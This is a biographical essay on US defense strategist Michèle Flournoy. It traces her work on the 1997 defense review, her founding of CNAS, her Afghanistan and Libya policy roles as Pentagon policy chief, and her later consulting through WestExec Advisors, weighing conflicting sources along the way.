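# Michèle Flournoy: A Professional Biography

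## Education, the Clinton Pentagon and the founding of CNAS

Michèle Flournoy (born 1960) is an American defense strategist who held senior civilian posts in the Pentagon under Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. She co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in 2007 and the consulting firm WestExec Advisors in 2017. WestExec's *Michèle Flournoy* lists her as managing partner of the firm and chair of CNAS. In 2020 many in Washington expected President-elect Joe Biden to make her Secretary of Defense, but he chose Lloyd Austin, a retired general.

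Civilians appointed by the president run the Pentagon. Below the secretary and deputy secretary are several under secretaries, each responsible for a field such as the budget or policy. Assistant secretaries run groups of offices within those fields, and deputy assistant secretaries run parts of those groups. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, or policy chief, usually ranks third in the Pentagon. The Joint Staff, made up mostly of military officers, works alongside the civilian staff and serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer.

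Most political appointees lose their jobs when the other party wins the White House, and many move to think tanks, which are research institutes that publish on public policy. Think tanks help a party out of power by keeping its former officials at work on their subjects, giving younger people a start, and producing plans its next administration can use. Flournoy has moved between government and think tanks several times. In *On patrol at the Pentagon*, a Centre for Public Impact interview from the first months of the Trump administration, she called her first move into government "a natural progression" from developing policy ideas to trying to carry them out.

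### Education and nuclear research

Flournoy earned a bachelor's degree in social studies from Harvard in 1983 and an M.Litt., a research master's degree, in international relations from Balliol College, Oxford, in 1986. She wrote for *Time* magazine during college summers and considered a career in journalism, according to *Michele Flournoy, Pentagon's Highest-Ranking Woman, Is Making Her Mark on Foreign Policy* (2011), a press profile that CNAS reposted. The nuclear arms race of the Reagan years drew her away from journalism. After Oxford she worked in Washington, first as a research analyst at the Center for Defense Information and, by 1989, at the Arms Control Association.

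From 1989 to 1993 she was a research fellow in international security at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. *The Making of Michèle Flournoy*, a February 2011 profile in Washingtonian, calls the fellowship "postdoctoral". That seems to be a mistake, because her official Department of Defense biography, *Michèle Flournoy*, lists her bachelor's and master's degrees but no doctorate.

At Harvard, Flournoy studied what would happen to nuclear weapons once the Cold War ended. She argued that the United States should help the new post-Soviet states tighten control over the weapons they had inherited, but also be ready to attack their nuclear command systems if those states turned hostile. A Washingtonian profile links her position to the Nunn-Lugar program, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Her advice about tightening control matches the program,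 but the profile gives no evidence that its sponsors got the idea from her. Joseph Nye, an international-relations scholar who knew her at Harvard and considers himself a friend, remembered her as "very much a centrist". She published *Nuclear Weapons after the Cold War* in 1993.

### Somalia, Haiti and the strategy office

Flournoy joined the Pentagon at the start of the Clinton administration and stayed for nearly six years. She told the Centre for Public Impact that her first job was to "help recreate a strategy office", a kind of internal think tank that the department then lacked. She rose to be both Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Strategy and Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategy and Threat Reduction. WestExec Advisors dates both posts only to the mid-1990s, but she was still deputy assistant secretary during the 1997 defense review. She oversaw three offices: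 one for strategy, one for military requirements, war plans and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and one for Russia, Ukraine and the rest of the former Soviet Union, which had been her subject at Harvard.

Much of her early work concerned smaller and messier conflicts. In October 1993 a battle in Mogadishu killed 18 American soldiers, and Clinton withdrew US forces from Somalia. Many officers concluded that the United States should keep out of collapsing states. Greg Newbold, a Marine who had commanded a unit in Mogadishu, thought this conclusion led people to overlook the practical lessons. He was surprised when Flournoy, then 33 and a junior appointee, arranged to interview him and his colleagues about those lessons. She wanted to know how troops could hold a city that militias controlled, and how to keep a guerrilla war from turning against them. Military officers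 tended to regard Clinton's civilian appointees as ignorant and condescending, but Newbold told Washingtonian that with Flournoy "there was a dialogue rather than a one-way conversation".

Haiti was her chance to apply what she had heard. In 1993 the USS *Harlan County* turned back from Port-au-Prince after a hostile crowd kept it from docking. The next year US forces returned in strength and restored the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown. Newbold credits Flournoy with part of the difference, saying she "was deeply involved in the planning, and the objectives were clearly stated." He is only one witness, and he later joined the board of her think tank, but he was there. Defense Secretary William Perry also gave her a medal for outstanding public service in 1996.

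### How a strategy sizes a force

To decide how many soldiers to keep, defense planners must know not only which enemies they might face but also what the forces must be able to do and, above all, how many of those things they must do at once. Planners call a rule that sets these requirements a force-planning construct. Flournoy (2006), in *Did the Pentagon Get the Quadrennial Defense Review Right?*, described its purpose as determining "what mix of military capabilities are needed and how much is enough". Analysts use war games and computer simulations to test whether forces of different sizes can meet the requirements, then estimate the cost of those that pass. If there isn't enough money, the secretary of defense must drop a task or accept a greater risk of failing at it.

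The Pentagon finished the first Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) in May 1997. A skeptical Republican Congress had required it by law, along with a panel of outsiders to check the result. William Cohen became Secretary of Defense in January 1997, when the work was already under way, and signed the final text. In *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* (1997), he explained that the planners started with threats, then moved to strategy, forces and finally money.

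They had Iraq and North Korea most in mind. The strategy had three parts: shaping the world in peacetime through bases, exercises and alliances, responding to crises, and preparing for stronger enemies later. The two-war standard, which fell under "responding", required US forces to be large enough to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Cohen argued that if the United States could fight only one such war, a second aggressor might strike while its forces were busy, allies might stop trusting American promises, and a president might hesitate to respond to one crisis for fear of leaving the other region exposed. He also argued that forces built for two wars would provide a reserve in case a single enemy proved stronger than expected.

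Analysts then simulated two overlapping wars set in 2006, one in Korea and one in Southwest Asia. They varied the warning time, the enemy's use of chemical and biological weapons, the size of the US force, and how much of it was already committed elsewhere when the first war began. In the basic case, a force slightly smaller than the existing one could win without much added risk. The analysts judged that short warning or chemical attacks would require a larger one. They settled on a force close to the existing one, with 10 active Army divisions and 20 Air Force fighter wings. It was still smaller than two complete forces, so scarce units such as bombers and radar planes would have to move from one war to the other.

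The Navy's requirement for 12 aircraft carriers, by contrast, came from a model of how many ships it takes to keep some on station overseas at all times. Cohen accepted that no single mission could determine the size of the whole force.

Money came last, and it pinched. The planners assumed a flat budget of about $250 billion a year. The Pentagon was spending about $44 billion of that on new weapons and wanted to reach $60 billion, but running costs kept eating the planned increases. They compared three ways of dividing the money:

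| | Focus on the near term | Focus on the distant future | Balance (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | about 1.42 million | 100,000–120,000 fewer | 1.36 million |
| Active Army divisions | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Fighter wings, active and reserve | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Yearly spending on new weapons | about $50 billion | at least $65 billion | about $60 billion |

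The United States had 1.45 million active troops in 1997, down from 2.13 million in 1989. The review set a new target of 1.36 million. Of the 90,000 troops to be cut, 60,000 were the result of the review, because the Pentagon had already planned to fall to 1.42 million by 2003. The number of attack submarines was to drop from 73 to 50, only two fewer than the 52 in earlier plans.

### Who wrote the review, and what it changed

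Biographical sketches often call Flournoy the "principal author" of the 1997 review. Washingtonian is inconsistent, saying both that she wrote it and that she helped craft it. The best evidence comes from studies of how the Pentagon produced the document. *Charting the Nation's Course* (Condray 1999), a thesis by an Air Force officer, draws on more than 20 interviews with participants. Condray counted seven panels with over 400 members, each panel led by one chair from the secretary's staff and one from the Joint Staff. The strategy panel, whose civilian chair came from Flournoy's part of the Pentagon, had to settle a dispute over early Joint Staff drafts. These had played down the two-war standard in favor of peacekeeping and humanitarian missions, and the other services protested that this favored the Army. The final strategy kept the standard and included the smaller missions alongside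 it.

More senior officials set the force numbers. By April 1997 three officials were combining the panels' work: William Lynn, who ran the secretary's program analysis office; Edward "Ted" Warner, the assistant secretary Flournoy served under as a deputy; and Lieutenant General David McCloud of the Joint Staff. Cohen kept the hardest decisions for meetings with the service chiefs and a few aides. The cuts to two fighter-jet programs did not come from any of the panels, and they startled people who had spent months working on the panels. Condray also found that the strategy reached many panels after they had started, and he quotes the complaint that it was "so all encompassing that it provided only marginal help" with the hard choices about money.

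The claim is too strong. Flournoy very probably had a large hand in the strategy, which was her job, but Cohen, the chiefs and several other officials developed the force structure. The two-war standard was older than the review, because Defense Secretary Les Aspin had adopted it in the 1993 Bottom-Up Review, on which Flournoy had also worked. The wording in the author's note to Flournoy's 2006 article, that she "played a key role", is more careful.

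Many readers thought the review had mainly protected the forces the services already had. Condray judged the force structure "almost completely unchanged". Foreign Policy In Focus, a left-leaning policy project, objected that the Pentagon had kept its emphasis on big regional wars even as the likely enemies grew weaker. It also pointed out that officials now defended the two-war requirement as a need in its own right, whatever happened in Korea or the Gulf. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued instead that the forces were too small for the strategy and the budget too small for the forces. *Quadrennial Review Process* (Thomason, Richanbach and colleagues, 1998), a study for the Pentagon, reported that some critics thought much of the work had been for show, to satisfy Congress.

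The National Defense Panel, an outside group set up by Congress, was kinder. In its *Assessment of the May 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review*, the panel welcomed the strategy as a step in the right direction but complained, in a passage Condray quotes, of "insufficient connectivity" between it and the forces and weapons that were supposed to follow from it.

The charge of protecting existing forces is mostly fair, although the analysts did test smaller forces and the steady budget gave no reason to expect drastic change. All three options in the table accepted the two-war standard. A planner who starts from that standard and tests it against Iraq and North Korea will tend to arrive at a force close to the one the same standard had produced four years earlier.

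### National Defense University and CSIS

After leaving the administration, Flournoy became a research professor at the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school in Washington. There she founded and led a five-member group to prepare ideas for the next review, due in 2001. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs sponsored the group, which started work in September 1999. Thomason and colleagues' first recommendation had been to prepare early. Flournoy edited the group's research into a book, *QDR 2001: Strategy-Driven Choices for America's Security*, whose subtitle implied a criticism of the 1997 review.

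She then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large bipartisan think tank in Washington, as a senior adviser. In 2001 she and a CSIS colleague, Kurt Campbell, published *To Prevail*, a book on the campaign against terrorism. The next year she told *The Washington Post* that preemptive strikes on an adversary's weapons of mass destruction might in some cases be "the best or only option" for averting a catastrophic attack on the United States. Critics have since quoted the remark against her because the George W. Bush administration was making preemption official doctrine that year, and invaded Iraq in March 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Flournoy's position was narrower. She endorsed strikes on weapons in some cases, and had said something similar about hostile post-Soviet states a decade earlier. Still, her remark lent a Democratic expert's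 support to the principle of preemption at an important time.

By 2005 the war in Iraq was going badly, and Flournoy went looking for people who had fought there. She called Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine captain whose memoir she had heard about, and invited him to dinner with several other officers. She asked about the strain on the volunteer force and about Afghanistan, which few people in Washington were then discussing. In 2006 she brought Fick to CSIS as a visiting fellow. In an article that spring on the new defense review, she praised the Pentagon for giving guerrilla wars and homeland defense the same weight as conventional war when sizing its forces, but criticized it for not describing the forces it wanted in the long term.

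### The founding of CNAS

Later in 2006 Flournoy and Campbell started raising money for their own think tank. John Hamre, the president of CSIS, told Washingtonian that they left because they were "committed Democrats" who wanted a more active part in the coming presidential election than CSIS would allow. CNAS opened in 2007 with Flournoy as president. It was officially bipartisan, and its board included Republicans such as Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, but its founders were widely known to be Democrats.

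The founders did not want CNAS to depend on government research contracts, as the RAND Corporation, the best-known defense think tank, largely does, so they needed private money. Washingtonian describes the search for funds but names none of the first donors.

In a 2007 paper, *The Inheritance and the Way Forward*, Campbell and Flournoy called for a foreign policy based on "common-sense pragmatism" rather than ideology, with realistic aims in places such as Iraq. This position was easy to agree with, but it gave little indication of how many troops should stay in Iraq or for how long.

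In March 2007, when the debate in Washington had narrowed to leaving Iraq at once or staying indefinitely, Flournoy and Shawn Brimley, a young CNAS scholar, proposed a middle course that became known as the "three nos". They argued that the United States should allow no regional war to spread from Iraq, no safe haven for al-Qaeda there, and no genocide among the country's religious groups. They assumed that large numbers of troops would come home, and kept the date of final departure flexible.

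Liberals were dismayed that a think tank close to the Democrats was offering the party's candidates a plan to keep tens of thousands of soldiers in Iraq with no end date. Their objection was reasonable, because any of the three disasters the plan was meant to prevent could always happen later, and the plan set no criteria for when a president should stop. It appealed to politicians because it let Democrats promise withdrawals without alarming the military, which Washingtonian treats as much of its purpose.

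The scholars whom CNAS gathered brought it more attention than the Iraq plan did. They favored counterinsurgency, a way of fighting guerrillas that puts protecting the population and building local government ahead of killing insurgents. The reasoning is that guerrillas hide among ordinary people, and soldiers can find them only if those people feel safe enough to talk and expect something from their government. Counterinsurgency takes many troops and a lot of money and time. Raids and roadblocks that humiliate a village produce what David Kilcullen, an adviser to General David Petraeus and a fellow at the center, called "accidental guerrillas", people who fight the Americans because of how the Americans behave.

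John Nagl, a retired Army officer who had helped Petraeus write the military's counterinsurgency manual, published an early CNAS paper urging the Army to make training foreign forces one of its main skills. Sarah Sewall, another member of the circle, had written the manual's introduction. Colin Kahl worked on Iraq and Vikram Singh on South Asia. Petraeus was then commanding in Iraq, and his successes there in 2007 gave counterinsurgency doctrine great prestige. Admiral Mike Mullen gave his first speech as chairman of the Joint Chiefs to a CNAS audience. Newbold saw a direct connection between Flournoy's 1994 interviews and the work on counterinsurgency, since the problems in Somalia had been much the same.

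The doctrine was also politically useful to Democrats. It let them say, with support from soldiers close to Petraeus, that Bush had fought his wars badly, without addressing whether the United States should be fighting them at all. As Washingtonian noted, the counterinsurgents still believed that redoubling a failing effort was better than giving it up.

Neither Flournoy nor Campbell joined Obama's presidential campaign, and CNAS papers seem to have had little effect on it. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who sat on the center's board and helped manage the campaign's defense policy, said that in the daily rush much of the work never reached the top staff. They instead noticed the people who had written it. After the election Flournoy helped lead Obama's transition team at the Pentagon, and he nominated her as policy chief in January 2009.

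Her colleagues followed quickly. James Miller, her deputy at CNAS, became her deputy again. A CNAS blog post about his Senate hearing, *Jim Miller Before the Senate* (2009), called him a "CNAS Old Boy". Kahl took charge of Middle East policy, Singh advised on South Asia, and Brimley joined without a fixed portfolio. Flournoy also brought in two people from outside the center. Janine Davidson, another counterinsurgency specialist, ran planning, and Kathleen Hicks, a colleague from CSIS, ran strategy and forces. Campbell went to the State Department as an assistant secretary, and Nagl stayed behind to become president of the center. Former co-workers called CNAS a "farm team" for the new administration. Within weeks, the White House had put Flournoy to work on a new strategy for Afghanistan.

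## Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, 2009–2012

Flournoy was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from February 2009 to February 2012. She served first under Robert Gates, whom Obama had kept on from the Bush administration, and from July 2011 under Leon Panetta.

### The policy chief's job

The under secretary for policy is the secretary of defense's main adviser on strategy and on dealings with other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that Congress created the post in 1978 and first spelled out its duties in 1986, to strengthen civilian authority over the military. Those duties include reviewing contingency plans, which officers draw up for possible wars. The under secretary's staff also write guidance on what the services should budget for, negotiate defense agreements, and represent the Pentagon at the National Security Council, where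 the president and the main departments settle foreign policy.

As under secretary, Flournoy did not command troops. Orders passed from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the generals and admirals who ran each region. She could question a commander's plan and urge the secretary to send it back, but only he could order a change. A profile in HuffPost (2011) overstated her authority when it credited her with "supervising regional commanders".

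Her influence therefore depended on whether her bosses listened. In *An Interview with Michèle Flournoy, Former Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, she told Luecke in 2012 that she had chosen bosses who would let her write "memos of conscience" and tell them at the last minute that they were about to make a terrible mistake and must call the president. She didn't say which decisions she had in mind. She said her biggest challenge was "the tyranny of the inbox", because urgent tasks could fill her day twice over and leave no time for strategy.

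Accounts of the size of her office vary. HuffPost reported about 700 staff and Washingtonian 900 analysts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Life Lessons Learned with Michèle Flournoy*, Flournoy recalled an organization of more than 600. She found the staff exhausted after years of war and asked supervisors to give everyone two weeks of training a year. When only two requests came in, she ruled that no supervisor could get the top performance rating without sending at least 80 percent of their staff to training. By her account, hundreds of requests arrived within weeks.

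### The confirmation hearing

The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Flournoy on January 15, 2009, five days before Obama took office. Moore (2009) reported in *Flournoy Vows Rebalance* that she promised a responsible end to the war in Iraq and called for sending more troops to Afghanistan quickly. Jim Webb, a Democratic senator and former Navy secretary, asked her how the United States would know that its mission in Afghanistan was complete. She said the aim was enough stability to keep the country from becoming a refuge for terrorists again, but admitted, "I can't tell you what that strategy is yet." She thus supported sending more troops before the new administration had decided on a strategy for them. The Senate confirmed her on February 9.

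### The Afghanistan review

Bruce Riedel, a longtime CIA official, led the administration's review of the war, with Flournoy and the diplomat Richard Holbrooke as co-chairs. They had 60 days and could build on three earlier reviews, by General Douglas Lute at the White House, Admiral Mullen at the Joint Staff and General Petraeus, who by then commanded US forces across the Middle East and Central Asia.

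Obama announced the result on March 27, 2009. He set a narrow goal, to "disrupt, dismantle and defeat" al-Qaeda, and reporters wondered whether he was abandoning counterinsurgency, the costly approach that Flournoy's think tank had championed. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Bruce Riedel, Ambassador Richard Holbrooke, and Michelle Flournoy* (2009), she answered that the plan was "very much a counterinsurgency approach towards that end."

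Her answer puzzled critics, since al-Qaeda's leaders were in Pakistan and most of the new soldiers were going to Afghanistan. The reasoning, which the Interagency Policy Group set out in a white paper on the review, ran roughly as follows:

1. Al-Qaeda was planning attacks on the United States from Pakistan, and would recover its old refuge in Afghanistan if the Taliban won there.
2. The Taliban's top leaders would not break with al-Qaeda, but many of their fighters had little ideological commitment. Some were young men without enough work, and might change sides.
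3. Those fighters would switch only if the Taliban were losing, and villagers would inform on the rest only if someone protected them from reprisals.
4. Protecting villagers took a great many soldiers. Americans would do it at first, while training Afghans to replace them.
5. Afghan soldiers could hold the ground only on behalf of a government that people accepted, so the United States also had to help improve local government, create farm jobs and reduce corruption.

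Flournoy described the middle of this chain to the Senate on April 1. *Strategy Looks to Defend Homeland, Policy Chief Says* (Garamone, 2009) quotes her hope "to essentially flip the foot-soldiers", which would isolate the senior leaders and make them easier to target.

The reviewers knew that several parts of their plan were weak. Holbrooke told reporters that even an excellent government in Kabul could not end the instability if western Pakistan stayed as it was, and Pakistan would allow no foreign troops on its soil. He admitted that to some extent "we don't know yet" what to do about corruption. The group wanted 134,000 Afghan soldiers and 82,000 police within two years, and accepted that other countries would have to pay for them for a long time. Riedel said nobody had yet settled the benchmarks for judging progress.

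### Biden's alternative and the troop increases

Vice President Joe Biden agreed that al-Qaeda was the enemy but doubted that the United States had to secure Afghanistan to defeat it. He preferred to strike terrorists from a distance, largely with drones, and avoid tying down an army in a country that al-Qaeda had mostly left. The two sides disagreed about whether Taliban gains would give al-Qaeda its refuge back, and whether American intelligence could find terrorists without soldiers living among the people. Kilcullen, the counterinsurgency adviser from Flournoy's old circle, warned that air strikes would kill civilians and drive angry Pakistanis toward al-Qaeda. According to Washingtonian, Flournoy argued inside the administration that little besides counterinsurgency could work.

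The first increase, of 21,000 troops, is weak evidence of Flournoy's influence because Obama had approved 17,000 of them in February, while the review was under way. He announced the other 4,000 with the new strategy, to train Afghan forces.

Soon after General Stanley McChrystal took command in June 2009, an argument began over what the review had committed the United States to do. Obama thought he had set a limited goal. Military officers read the strategy as an order to protect 30 million Afghans and told him this would take tens of thousands more soldiers. White House officials began to feel that the military was limiting the president's options. The review had made this dispute likely by pairing a limited goal with a very large-scale method without specifying how many troops the method required.

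In December Obama agreed to send 30,000 more troops and announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. Washingtonian calls the Riedel review the basis for this second increase. That is fair with respect to strategy, since Flournoy had helped commit the administration to counterinsurgency before anyone had worked out the full cost. It is harder to credit her with the size of the increase. McChrystal requested the troops, Gates, Mullen and Petraeus supported a large increase, and Obama set the date for withdrawals to begin.

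Flournoy became one of the main public defenders of the administration's Afghanistan policy. Testifying with Petraeus before skeptical Republican senators in June 2010, she insisted that beginning to withdraw troops in July 2011 would not mean abandoning the country. "We are not moving anytime soon," she told Lindsey Graham. The administration was telling Americans that the war would wind down while telling Afghans that the United States would not leave them, and Flournoy had to make both messages credible.

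### What the surge achieved

The American force peaked at about 110,000, according to Military Times' *Afghanistan War Commission hears from vets as it tackles troop surge* (2025). Washingtonian reported in early 2011 that the previous year had been the deadliest so far for American troops. Civilian casualties, mostly caused by the Taliban, had risen sharply, and the north was growing more violent. President Hamid Karzai had taken the July 2011 date as a sign that Washington was losing its will, and had become harder to influence. While keeping its own approach, the administration had also expanded the one Biden preferred, carrying out 118 drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, three times the number in 2008.

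Civilian experts, whom the strategy needed as much as soldiers, also ran short. Flournoy and Thomas Nides of the State Department helped find about 1,000 of them to work in Afghanistan. She recalled that when officials asked for another thousand, there weren't any, because the government had never paid for a reserve of them.

In 2020, the United States agreed to leave Afghanistan under a deal that the Trump administration negotiated with the Taliban in Doha. President Biden carried out the withdrawal in August 2021. The Afghan forces that were supposed to replace the Americans did not hold. The Afghan government collapsed, and the Taliban returned to power (KabulNow, 2026).

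The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the war, heard from people who had helped run the surge. Its *Obama-Era Afghanistan War Surge Debated By Key U.S. and Afghan Leaders* (2025) summarizes their testimony. Jawed Ludin, a former Afghan deputy foreign minister, thought the war was already unwinnable by 2009 and that the surge only intensified it. Lute said officials had put enormous energy into making decisions and too little into checking how people on the ground were carrying them out. Michael Nagata, an American general who had worked in Pakistan, blamed the announced time limit for making Pakistani leaders doubt that the United States was serious. David Sedney, who had handled Afghanistan in Flournoy's own office, said there was "no single villain" and no one error that explained the failure.

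If the time limit ruined the surge, a longer commitment might have worked and Flournoy's argument would still hold, but if Ludin is right, more time would only have brought more casualties. Brookings' *A preliminary verdict on Afghanistan strategy* takes something like the first view, faulting the United States for neglecting the war, rushing a surge and then pulling out too fast. Task & Purpose, a military news site, published the opposite argument, that counterinsurgency itself was a mistake because it confused short-term effects with lasting success.

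The outcome is evidence mainly against the last step of the argument for counterinsurgency. After the surge, the United States tried for another decade to build a government that Afghans would fight for, and failed. Biden's plan was never tried alone, so it might have failed as well.

Flournoy was still defending the policy in 2012, when she told Luecke that the plan for handing the war to the Afghans was "difficult but I believe still workable". She was more critical at the Council on Foreign Relations early in Biden's presidency. She said officials considering a shift to counterinsurgency should have had a historian in the room to explain which past campaigns had succeeded and under what conditions, which would have been "extremely helpful, to avoid some of those mistakes". She added that Americans are prone to overconfidence about changing other countries, and that policymakers sometimes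 need an "appetite suppressant" before they set their goals. The admission is substantial, but her point about history is odd because her own circle had included some of the country's best-known students of counterinsurgency.

### Libya

In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorized force to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi, who was crushing an uprising. American, French and British aircraft began the bombing, and NATO soon took over. According to some biographical accounts, Flournoy helped persuade Obama to intervene.

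The best evidence of Flournoy's role in the Libya decision comes from HuffPost, which reported that June that she had "pushed hard within the administration" for a measured intervention. The report doesn't describe a meeting or memo, or say that she changed Obama's mind. Brooks (2012), in *Former Pentagon official talks Obama foreign policy*, says only that she contributed to policy on Libya. Press accounts at the time gave most of the credit to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, UN ambassador Susan Rice, and White House adviser Samantha Power. Gates opposed the intervention and had publicly warned that even a no-fly zone would have to begin with an attack on Libya's air defenses. If HuffPost is right, Flournoy was arguing against Gates, her boss. She very likely favored intervention, but the claim that she persuaded the president is unproven.

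She stood by the operation afterwards, citing Libya to Luecke in 2012 as an example of the "collective action" that the United States was uniquely able to bring about. The case for intervening was that Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, a rebel city of several hundred thousand people, and that allies were willing to share the work without American ground troops.

Critics object that the mission in Libya changed from protecting civilians to overthrowing the government, with no serious plan for what would follow. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October 2011. Militias then fought for control of the country, looted weapons spread across the region, and civil war broke out in 2014. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had failed to verify the threat to civilians before joining the intervention. Obama said the same year that failing to plan for the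 aftermath was probably his worst mistake. The criticism applies particularly to Flournoy's office because the under secretary for policy is supposed to consider what happens after a military campaign, though the State Department, the White House and the allies shared that responsibility.

### Two strategies in two years

Flournoy, who had helped with the 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, directed the 2010 review, which Gates released that February. The two-war standard had assumed mainly conventional enemies, but Flournoy's team expected future threats to look more like current ones, such as guerrillas, homemade bombs, missiles and attacks on computer networks. They still tested the force against two regional aggressors, but they also tested it against other combinations of tasks, including a regional war, a major stabilization operation and a disaster at home, all at the same time. Stabilization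 means keeping order and rebuilding government in a war-torn country, as the United States was trying to do in Afghanistan.

The review also called for putting the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan into military doctrine and training, which Washingtonian considered a key victory for Flournoy and her allies. After Vietnam, the Army had discarded much of what it knew about counterinsurgency, partly in the hope of never fighting such a war again.

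Financial and political pressures soon worked against large military commitments. In February 2011, Gates told cadets at West Point that any future secretary who advised sending another big army into Asia, the Middle East or Africa should "have his head examined". Flournoy was also warning that defense spending was unsustainable. According to HuffPost, her favorite examples were that the Navy had planned to buy 32 advanced destroyers but could afford three, and that the Air Force had wanted 132 B-2 bombers but got 20. In August 2011, Congress passed a budget law that led the Pentagon to cut about $487 billion from its planned spending over ten years.

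Obama presented the Defense Strategic Guidance at the Pentagon in January 2012. It shifted attention toward Asia and the Pacific, where China was growing stronger, and stated that US forces would "no longer be sized to conduct large-scale, prolonged stability operations". This removed one of the most expensive missions from the calculation of how many soldiers the country needed. Within weeks the Pentagon announced plans to shrink the active Army from about 570,000 to 490,000 soldiers. The guidance also relaxed the requirement for a second war. While fighting one major war, the military had to be able to deny another aggressor its aims or inflict unacceptable harm on it, but not necessarily to defeat it outright.

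The Pentagon planned to avoid losing its counterinsurgency expertise again, carry out smaller missions with few troops, and keep the ability to rebuild a larger force if necessary. The risk was that a president might still order a long occupation before the Army had time to grow.

Panetta credited Flournoy with helping to set the department's priorities through both documents. But the guidance moved away from the kind of war she had argued for in 2009. The budget law, the fighting in Afghanistan and Obama's own wishes explain the shift better than a change in her views does.

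### Departure and rank

In December 2011 Flournoy announced that she would leave early the next year to "rebalance" her life. She told the Associated Press that the job was "all-consuming" and took a toll on her family. Breaking Defense reported speculation that Obama's reelection campaign wanted her help, and after leaving she did help organize former officials to defend his national security record during the 2012 campaign. Breaking Defense also described her as a keen supporter of Obama from very early on, which is doubtful because HuffPost had reported that she backed Clinton in the 2008 primaries. James Miller, her deputy, succeeded her.

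Time called Flournoy the highest-ranking woman ever in the Pentagon hierarchy, and many biographies have repeated the claim. It holds if the policy chief is the department's third-ranking official, as people in Washington usually assume. But the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, as in force during her tenure, ranked the policy chief below the secretary, the deputy secretary, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Sheila Widnall, Secretary of the Air Force from 1993 to 1997, had therefore formally ranked higher than Flournoy. The claim is stronger as a description of Flournoy's influence over strategy across the department.

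Two women have since held the higher post of deputy secretary. Christine Fox served in an acting capacity from December 2013 to May 2014. In February 2021, Kathleen Hicks, who had started as an intern in Flournoy's office in the 1990s, became the first woman the Senate confirmed to the job.

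## Consulting, the return to CNAS and WestExec Advisors

After leaving the Pentagon in 2012, Flournoy became a senior adviser at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and stayed until 2017. Jonathan Guyer, who investigated her consulting career for the liberal magazine The American Prospect in 2020, found that BCG had signed no contracts with the Defense Department before she joined. Its defense contracts then grew from $1.6 million in 2013 to $32 million in 2016. Guyer doesn't connect her with any particular contract, and BCG may have hired her because it had already decided to enter the defense market, so she may not have caused the growth.

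She also sat on the boards of several companies that worked for the government. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020) lists Rolls-Royce North America from 2012 to 2015, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation from 2013 to 2017, and CSRA, an information-technology company, from 2015 to 2018. She also belonged at various times to advisory boards for the Pentagon, the president and the director of the CIA. Guyer objects that members of such boards see sensitive information, which can help them attract and serve corporate clients. Members have to file ethics disclosures, which the public can't read.

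### Chief executive of CNAS

In May 2014 Flournoy returned to the think tank she had co-founded, this time as chief executive. CNAS (2014) announced her appointment the day after the Senate confirmed her predecessor, Robert Work, as deputy secretary of defense.

Sources disagree about when Flournoy stepped down as chief executive of CNAS. Booz Allen's proxy statement ends her term in 2016, but *Flournoy to Transition to Board of Directors December 31* (2017), a CNAS press release from October, called her the current chief executive and gave December 31, 2017, as her last day in the role. The CNAS date is more reliable because it comes from her employer at the time. It also fits a January report by Defense News (2018) that Victoria Nuland, a former State Department official, was succeeding her.

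The founders of CNAS sought private money in 2007 so that it would not have to rely on government research contracts. Some of that money later came from defense contractors, which relied on government contracts. According to Guyer, contractors gave at least $3.8 million while Flournoy was chief executive. CNAS received about $48 million in contributions from 2013 to 2017, so their share was probably near 8 percent. That is too little to make a think tank dependent on the industry, though contractors have a stake in what it recommends. Guyer doesn't name these donors or link any gift to a publication. CNAS had an annual budget of about $9 million, and Guyer reports that Flournoy's pay was $452,000 a year by 2017.

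### The founding of WestExec

After Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election, Flournoy considered an offer to become deputy to James Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, but withdrew during the vetting. Two younger Obama officials, Sergio Aguirre and Nitin Chadda, wanted her to join a strategic advisory firm they planned to start. Aguirre had been chief of staff to Samantha Power at the United Nations, and Chadda had advised Defense Secretary Ash Carter. They needed a famous name to attract clients. Strategic advisory firms advise companies on governments and world affairs without registering as lobbyists. Henry Kissinger had pioneered the business, and William Cohen, who signed the 1997 defense review, had his own firm.

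Flournoy agreed on condition that they recruit another former official, because she did not want the firm to rest on her reputation alone. After several turned them down, Antony Blinken joined. He had worked for Joe Biden for almost two decades and had been Obama's last deputy secretary of state. WestExec Advisors' *Michèle Flournoy and Tony Blinken Form Global Strategic Advisory Firm* announced the two as managing directors. The firm took its name from West Executive Avenue, the closed street beside the West Wing of the White House.

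WestExec started in 2017, held a launch party in April 2018 and found clients mostly by word of mouth. Flournoy explained the business that May in an interview for The Intercept's *Former Obama Officials Help Silicon Valley Pitch the Pentagon*. WestExec helped American companies working abroad deal with outside risks, and technology firms work out how to sell to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the police. Its advisers were "people recently coming out of government", mostly former deputies whose knowledge and contacts were still current.

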